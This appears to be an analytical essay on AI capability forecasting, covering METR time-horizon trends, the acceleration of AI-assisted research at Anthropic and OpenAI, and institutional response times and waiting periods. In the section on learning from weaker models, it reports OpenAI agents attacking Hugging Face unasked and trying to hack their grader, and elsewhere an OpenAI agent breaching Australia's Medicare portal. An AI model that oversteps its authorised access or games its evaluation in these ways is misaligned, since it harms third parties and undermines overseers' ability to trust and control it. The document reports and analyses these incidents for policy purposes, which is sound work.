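Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 10.8 minutes, twice the measured 5.4, and misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10%. In minutes, the squared errors are 29 and 299, so the error on the newer model counts ten times as much. In logarithms, they are 0.48 and 0.009, so the error on GPT-4 counts more than 50 times as much. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

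A sigmoid with a midpoint in June 2025 and a ceiling of 220 minutes can pass through the data point for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only if it rises very steeply beforehand. That curve would give GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds in March 2023, while METR's estimate is 5.4 minutes. The five-minute difference hardly affects the average error in minutes, even though the curve is wrong by a factor of about 15.

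Neither method is always right, but the uncertainty in METR's estimates favours using logarithms here. The errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so the longest horizons are the least certain in minutes. GPT-5's 95% interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's from 81 to 411. The sigmoid's bend depends on the 2025 models gaining a fairly constant 10 to 12 minutes a month between April and November, and these intervals are far too wide to establish that.

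METR's error ranges are also too wide to reveal a distant ceiling, because its estimate of a model's time horizon can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. A logistic curve lies below the exponential it started from by a fraction h/L, where h is the current horizon and L is the ceiling. For a model with a three-hour horizon, a ceiling of 1,000 hours lowers the curve by 0.3%, one of 100 hours by 3% and one of 12 hours by 25%. At the end of 2025, METR's data could not have distinguished a curve that would level off at 12 hours from one that would level off at 1,000 hours or never.

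### Two predicted plateaus and what happened next

Newer models soon exceeded the 220-minute ceiling implied by the June 2025 sigmoid. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, though its interval reached down to 110. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

The change of tasks complicates this comparison. If the new tasks raised the sigmoid's ceiling by as much as they raised GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling would be about 340 minutes, slightly above the low estimate for Opus 4.6 but far below the next result. Tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first* reports that in March 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

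The two-part model fit the record slightly longer. Its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, when the trend reaches about seven hours, and then flattens. In the model, reasoning is about half developed by then and base ability has little left to add, so the horizon could at most roughly double again, to about 14 hours. Models that can do a working week of about 40 hours are well beyond that.

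Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only in the absence of a breakthrough, so they could reply that one must have occurred. But no measurement could count against their model unless somebody can identify the breakthrough without looking at the horizon. They are still right that data on the early part of a curve can't rule out a later plateau. They also called for checks like this one on which models forecast progress more accurately.

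The OECD paper's "Progress Stalls" scenario is more precise, with the horizon levelling off at 274 minutes (about four and a half hours). The table compares all the paper's rules and the linear path from the earlier example with what METR found six and 15 months after GPT-5.

| Path from GPT-5's 137 minutes | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 274 minutes | At most 4.6 hours | At most 4.6 hours |
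| Gains 68.5 minutes every 7 months | 3.3 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Each doubling takes 30% longer | 4.1 hours | 8.4 hours |
| Every doubling takes 7 months | 4.1 hours | 10 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 4.1 hours | 11 hours |
| METR's measurements | About 12 hours | About a working week |

METR's results exceeded all five paths. Starting from GPT-5's revised 214 minutes would raise the first five rows by just over half, but the fastest path would still reach only about 18 hours by November. For software tasks, the results rule out both a stall at the 2025 level and growth along the linear path. But Hobbs and colleagues used the 274 minutes only to make their scenario concrete. Progress could still stall at 100 hours or 1,000, and abilities that depend on vision or judgment could stall much lower.

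### Measuring beyond 16 hours

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, testers need tasks that it fails. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts 19 software tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. So few difficult tasks remained that the interval around its estimated task length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

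At 3.6 months per doubling, that interval covers 13 months of progress. Suppose some danger arrives at a horizon of 40 hours. The measurement of Opus 4.6 could mean either that the danger had already arrived or that it was more than ten months away. Governments would need to treat those two cases very differently.

Running out of tasks can also make progress appear to plateau. As models approach 100% on a fixed set of tasks, their scores flatten, even if the models are still improving quickly. METR prints its warning about measurements above 16 hours next to the estimates, but someone who copied only the numbers could plot a convincing S-curve that flattened because of the test's limits rather than the models'.

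New tasks help, but they take time to write and even longer to check, and the tasks METR needs double in length every few months. A task that takes a working month costs a month's pay for each person who attempts it. This is probably why METR relies increasingly on estimated times, which make the trend depend more on human guesses as it approaches the task lengths that matter most.

Very long tasks pose a deeper problem because, as Cotra points out, hardly any project is a single month-long task in the way that fixing a bug can be a one-hour task. Big projects usually consist of smaller pieces that several people can do in parallel. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might divide up the work while others did the pieces, and together they could keep making progress on projects of almost any size. The horizon, measured by how long one person would need alone, could then rise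 sharply without a comparable gain in ability.

Cotra thinks splitting long projects into short tasks probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to see the whole might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring how long a large team of people would take instead. Even if splitting works only partly, it matters for early warning, because a danger that seems several doublings away, since it requires a year-long project, could arrive soon after agents master tasks of a week or two.

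### The capability index and real work

The public capability index doesn't depend on human task times, so it gives a partly separate check. It has recently risen by 14 points a year, roughly double its pace until early 2024. The yearly gain would fall in a plateau, and it hasn't fallen so far. METR's latest doubling time would correspond to nearly 17 points a year by the earlier rule of thumb, so the two measures agree fairly well.

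Anthropic may be progressing faster than this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment in which METR found that the company has gained points on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. If that continues, the public line should bend upwards.

But the index measures performance on benchmarks, and high scores don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

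Internal data from AI companies point the same way. Faisal reports Naam's calculation that, at an 80% success rate, horizons on the tasks employees assign are about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Shorter horizons don't by themselves imply a different curve, because a constant fraction of an exponential has the same doubling time. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap between real work and the benchmark trend is widening. If so, capability on real work may be growing more slowly than the tests suggest. But a few months of data from one company can't distinguish slower exponential growth from linear growth or the approach to a plateau.

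Judgment is harder still to place on a curve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that new models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests for other AI systems, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz still expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

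### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls that in early 2025 he saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. He estimated that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate by this measure, without the large jumps he had thought possible. Models reached an eight-hour horizon about six months after GPT-5.

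Cotra, who works at METR, made the opposite mistake and forecast too little progress. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The seven-month doubling trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. She thought there was a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. In March she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours on similar tasks by December, if horizons that long could be measured.

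METR's November figure of 40 hours, a working week, is close to the top of Cotra's January range and well short of her March guess. Going from five hours to 40 in about a year takes three doublings, one every four months, in line with METR's figure for models released since 2023. Cotra had relied too heavily on the old trend in January and may have overreacted to one noisy measurement in March. The tests changed in between, so the November figure isn't a clean check on either forecast.

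Kwa and colleagues' forecast of a one-month horizon in mid-2029 also looks too late. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 40 hours would grow to a working month of 167 hours by about mid-2027. Even if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, the horizon would reach that length in early 2028.

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have also been surprised. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared METR's Anthropic assessment with forecasts they had made less than three months earlier. Even in the most aggressive of those forecasts, the AI-driven speed-up they now infer had less than a 4% chance.

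All of these forecasts cover the same short boom, so their errors are closer to one observation than to many. If progress had stalled in 2026, the same forecasters would probably have looked too optimistic. Still, a government that had planned around METR's seven-month trend would have had less warning time than it expected.

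## Does AI that helps build AI rule out steady growth?

Extrapolating a trend works only while its causes stay the same. Until recently, people did nearly all AI research, and the field added researchers and chips at a fairly regular rate. AI systems now do part of that work. If every new model speeds up research on the next one, capability could rise faster than the straight line it has followed on the index. But AI research also gets harder as it advances, and AI's help may only offset that, in which case capability might stay on the line.

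### How the loop works

A company trains a model that is better at research than its predecessor. Its researchers use many copies of the model to write code, run experiments and analyse results. They find improvements sooner, such as a more efficient design or a better training method, and build them into the next model, which is even better at research. This loop doesn't need full automation. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI already contributes to it by producing training data for later models.

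Two things limit how much AI can speed up its own development. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort. They also have to test their ideas with experiments, which need computing power that extra AI labour can't replace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own research, adds that somebody must write the evaluations, build the infrastructure and catch the bugs in a training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

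A simple model shows when the loop speeds up. Suppose researchers have just doubled the efficiency of their algorithms, and the next doubling will take d times as much research as the last. Over the same period, better AI, more staff and more chips have raised the company's research output per month by a factor of m. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d/m.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, one doubling takes about eight months. The table starts from that doubling time and uses d = 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

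| Growth in research output per doubling (m) | Length of successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months, 6, 4.5, 3.4 | Speeds up, and all later doublings would fit into 32 months |
| 1.5 | 8 months, 8, 8, 8 | Holds steady |
| 1.2 | 8 months, 10, 12.5, 15.6 | Fades |

If returns are logarithmic and training compute grows steadily, a constant doubling time gives a straight line on the capability index. So growth can stay steady even when AI does most of the research, provided that m stays close to d. Once hiring slows, AI labour could keep progress steady, as rising numbers of researchers did in the chip industry.

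In this model, a single boost to research speed makes progress faster only temporarily. Suppose a new coding tool makes every researcher twice as fast and then never improves. The next doubling comes sooner, but after that m depends on hiring and new chips again, and the shorter interval leaves less time for both, so progress slows back towards its old pace. Progress stays faster only if AI helps more with each new AI model.

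### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, who interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

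METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

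The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The two versions of the index also differ. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. Coding matters more than mathematics for the research loop, so Anthropic's index may be a better early signal of a loop but a worse guide to AI in general.

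METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

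Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The factor of 1.9 comes with a public graph, but the 80% is based only on METR's judgment.

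The assessment also shows how late a warning can reach the public. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that sustains progress at twice the fastest pace reached before AI contributed much. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2 and that a higher true figure was considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

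METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But it says those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, nearly four months passed before METR could say so publicly. At the doubled pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

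### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more. Her calculation has three steps, and each adds an assumption.

The first assumption is that progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, and that compute is still growing at its old rate. Suppose each contributes one point of progress a year. To double the total to four points while compute still contributes one, algorithms would have to contribute three, three times as much as before. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of progress from the start, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

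Next, she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard formula in economics,

rate of algorithmic progress = k · √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute gets no extra boost, doubling the rate requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much.

The last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide a bigger boost every month to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the boost would need to be roughly tenfold, but calls the figure very uncertain. A tenfold boost means that researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. That is more than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times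 as much done.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. If labour mattered twice as much as experiment compute, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take four times as much labour instead of just over six. If labour mattered half as much as compute, it would take nearly 16 times as much labour. If the calculation starts from the all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of a doubling, its first two steps give only about a threefold increase in labour.

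Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold, which is close to her estimate but only weak support for it. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a stricter standard, under which a fourfold acceleration means that Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI help if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into each hour. In spring 2026, Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

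Code output gives another estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who assumes the code is as good and as concise as before, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. One reader objects that faster coding lets a team test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often. The labour uplift could therefore be anywhere from about twofold to 12-fold. But if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, the uplift must be well above twofold, because experiments and training runs also limit that pace.

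### A straight line to the end of 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, responded to METR's findings with new forecasts on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. They ask when this will lead to a superhuman AI researcher, which roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI.

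| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
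| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from AI. In the straight-line forecast, AI's research judgment, meaning its skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, keeps improving at its recent pace and still surpasses that of human researchers by about the end of 2027. The full model includes further acceleration, but that explains only part of why its date is earlier. Its typical run also starts with better AI, whose research judgment already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026.

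All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that broadly superhuman AI will arrive before 2028. Before the update, the highest chance any of them gave to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 was 50%.

This is a serious problem for the idea that steady growth leaves ample time, because even on a straight line, a small gap or a high speed makes the warning time short. The end of 2027 is less than 14 months after the date of the forecast. If progress immediately fell back to its earlier rate, which was 1.9 times slower, the gap would close in about 26 months, around the start of 2029. A gap twice as large as Lifland and colleagues think would close at about the same time if progress kept its current speed. A response that took three years would come too late in either case.

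A superhuman AI researcher would also remove the best reason to expect growth to stay linear. As long as people do the parts of research that AI can't, their limited number and speed limit progress. Once AI can do all of it, only the supply of chips and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would still slow progress.

The exact dates are less reliable than this argument. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for fully automated coding three to five years later, partly because the group had become less optimistic about speed-ups before full automation. In August 2026, the group reported that its timelines had hardly changed. Then one assessment, most of whose key evidence is secret, shortened them by years. Forecasts that move this much in 11 months depend heavily on a few uncertain inputs, especially how close AI's research judgment already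 is to people's.

Other observers have moved in the same direction, though some less far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, whose definition of "slow takeoff" still describes fast change, predicts very rapid progress very soon.

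### Research automation at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes more about its own research than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to its September report of the same main title, covers how much researchers use agents and what they get from them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results for tasks that researchers delegated and agents completed without intervention.

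| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In METR's success curve, the odds of success rise in proportion to the time horizon if α is 1, the value that fits the gap between the two March figures. The odds rose 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones, so the 50% horizon would have doubled roughly every four or five months. That is close to METR's benchmark trend, although the horizon itself would be only two to three hours. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly, but at an 80% success rate. Both findings can be true if agents are learning to do harder tasks faster than they are becoming dependable.

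Some of the improvement may not be due to better models. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, and researchers probably got better at choosing what to delegate. According to the September report, people had intervened to help agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months.

Use of the agents is growing fast. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. By October, those figures had risen to 5.7 days and $2,400. But running time only measures activity, and some of that activity produces what researchers call "AI slop". In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. That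 suggests the agents are very useful but far from able to replace the team.

Anthropic's equivalent measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Claude did some of the rating itself. If those tasks took people no time, and AI didn't help with the rest, researchers would be only about 1.35 times as productive. To reach Cotra's tenfold figure, AI would also have to speed up the other 74% of the work more than sevenfold. The share may have grown a lot by October, but the gap is another reason to treat tenfold as a high estimate.

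There is also evidence that doesn't depend on tasks or surveys. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. This suggests that OpenAI has sped up as well as Anthropic. The cause is unclear, and could include larger training runs, more training on code, or help from AI. OpenAI researchers do credit its coding agent, Codex, with helping to generate key ideas for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people.

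### A loop or a one-time jump?

Sceptics accept that Anthropic's scores have risen faster. They mostly dispute what caused it and whether it will continue.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that speedup to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has had one doubling, at different times, so the industry's frontier isn't moving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

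This objection is strong because it explains why the acceleration is smaller when METR includes all developers. It also shows that a change in training methods can keep progress faster for a long time without much help from AI, contrary to the simple model above. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the remaining speed-up. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is better.

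Much also depends on one model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that its scores may have jumped because Anthropic trained an unusually large model, in which case later progress could fall back towards the old trend. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises for its internal benchmarks. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a straight line, which still rose 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. Size therefore seems to explain at most part of the acceleration. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named hiring as one of the biggest factors.

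The limits on computing power are harder to judge. If progress depended almost entirely on large experiments, faster researchers would mostly spend their time waiting for chips. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown a lot. METR found that training compute at Anthropic didn't grow any faster, yet progress sped up, which counts against the strictest version of this objection. But the agents also cost money to run. dprkay estimates that the heaviest users at OpenAI doubled their spending on tokens in about five weeks, and that even with large discounts the company could afford only a few more doublings.

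Research judgment may be the tightest limit, because a computer can check whether code runs but not whether a research direction was worth a month's work. METR's assessment covers only well-specified tasks. OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' judgment, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. If deciding what to do takes up a tenth of a researcher's time and AI doesn't help with it, the researcher can become at most ten times as productive, however fast everything else gets. OpenAI expects such tasks to take up a growing share of people's effort. But a limit that allows a tenfold speed-up would still allow progress at today's rate. The limit may also not last, since one researcher told OpenAI they had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would.

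Future scores should help decide between these explanations. A one-time improvement in training would leave Anthropic's index on its new straight line, at about 29 points a year, while a strengthening loop would make the line steeper. The difference would be hard to see at first. If the rate rose from 29 points a year to 40, the extra gain after three months would be less than three points, and two versions of what appears to be the same underlying model already differ by more than one and a half points. Outsiders would probably need at least six months of scores to be confident that the line was bending, which is about half of the time left on the straight-line forecast.

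## Could institutions use the time, and can more be bought?

With warning time, researchers can study dangerous behaviour in models that are still too weak to do much harm, and developers can fix a fault before the next model makes it worse. Evaluators can build harder tests, and governments can pass laws and negotiate agreements. Some of this work takes weeks and some takes more than a decade, so a path can leave enough time for new tests but not for a treaty.

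### Learning from weaker models

Weak models are useful for safety research only if they already misbehave in ways that stronger ones might. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense for this reason. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

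He thinks this has changed. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked, and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The attack gave researchers a clear example of dangerous behaviour while injuring nobody and doing little economic damage, as people who argue for gradual progress would predict. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In that time, developers would have to find the cause of the faults, change their training and check that the change worked.

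Testers are already struggling to keep up. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on its abilities quickly. The model did so well that METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks to find the limit. Based partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

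Anthropic had a similar problem in February, when most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A year's warning helps much less if evaluators spend most of it building the test that would confirm the danger.

### How long have responses taken?

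The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to regulate AI by law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and legislators took until December 2023 to agree on its main terms. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) describes those powers.

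The process took 63 months, and drafting and bargaining took up about half of that. Most of the last two years was a transition period meant to give companies and regulators time to prepare, so a legislature in a hurry could have moved faster.

Arms control has been slower. Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years before agreeing, on 21 November 2026, to start developing rules. Experts now have two years to draw up a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026).

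A government can take months even to learn of an incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A more serious attack that spread within days could have been over before the government heard about it.

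Companies can act faster when they want to. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. The company had begun working with them by the time he published a second essay 11 weeks later.

The table compares the three government examples with the warning times from the OECD example, in which the time horizon rises from GPT-5's 137 minutes to 43,830 minutes. Each percentage is the share of the warning time that a response as long as the government example would take.

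| Response | Duration | Linear path (370 years) | Each doubling takes 30% longer (15 years) | Every doubling takes 7 months (4.9 years) | Each doubling takes 10% less time (3.4 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News of the Medicare breach reaching the government | About 3 months | Under 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| The AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers | 5.3 years | 1% | 34% | 109% | 155% |
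| UN rules on autonomous weapons, if the experts finish on time | 15 years | 4% | 98% | 310% | 440% |

The linear path would give governments about 25 times as long as the UN's talks took. On the slowing path, talks that slow would finish with only a few months to spare. If every doubling takes seven months, a law that took as long as the AI Act would come about five months too late. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach the danger level in two and a half years, less than half the time the AI Act took. A plateau below the danger level would leave time for any of these responses.

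These comparisons are somewhat unfair to governments, which can start before the warning comes. The Commission already has its powers and can use them on the next model without negotiating a new law. But that helps only with dangers the existing law covers. For any other danger, lawmakers have to start again at their usual speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello.

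### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research is met only if progress reaches twice the fastest earlier pace. Cotra explains that AI automating research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that it hadn't reached that pace, and news stories such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this. The private version of its report was less definite, although according to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

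On 5 November, the public learned of METR's view that Anthropic's models of 15 July, 113 days earlier, had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic took about a month of that time to publish its own report. METR's investigation lasted 11 weeks, and the findings came out a week after it ended.

That is very fast compared with legislation, and METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the delay probably did little harm this time. A similar delay would matter more if AI research were close to full automation. When the straight-line forecast came out, it put a superhuman AI researcher less than 14 months away, and 113 days is more than a quarter of that time.

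Anthropic's case in August was defensible, since no available measurement can distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of two. But an early-warning threshold is of little use if a company treats a borderline estimate as not having met it. By early November, Anthropic was warning prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on the policy and METR's findings, Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it by then.

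Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself. It acknowledged that, because of Anthropic's redactions, readers must rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them.

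### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early have to rely on weak evidence and may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, while governments that wait for strong evidence may act too late.

The AI Act illustrates the first risk. The Commission published its proposal 19 months before ChatGPT was released and didn't include specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Still, if the Commission had waited for ChatGPT and the process had taken as long, the enforcement powers would have taken effect in 2028.

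The dilemma is less severe on the linear path in the table, where a government could spend five years gathering better evidence and use up little more than 1% of its warning time. With seven-month doublings, five years would use up all of it.

Governments and companies can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance how to respond to a particular measurement, so that the slow bargaining happens before the result comes in. This works only if the measurement is reliable and the company making it has no reason to skew the result. Anthropic's threshold met neither condition well.

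### Would a waiting period gain a year?

If institutions can't respond faster, developers could slow down instead. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used it to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier.

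The speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer couldn't use a significantly stronger new model to improve future models. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own after training each model that advances the frontier. Its researchers can still use the new model for safety work during those 14 days, so the rule should favour safety research slightly.

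Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

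A simple formula shows why. Suppose each new model makes researchers s times as fast as the last one did. During a wait of w days, they do as much as they could have done in w/s days with the new model. If the wait ends before the next model is ready, it delays that model by

delay = w × (1 − 1/s).

If s is 1.5, a 60-day wait delays progress by 20 days per generation of models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, an assumption he considers optimistic. The total delay would then be 120 days, close to Gould and Bostock's result. A 14-day wait would give a total delay of 28 days. To gain a full year, companies would have to wait about six months after every model.

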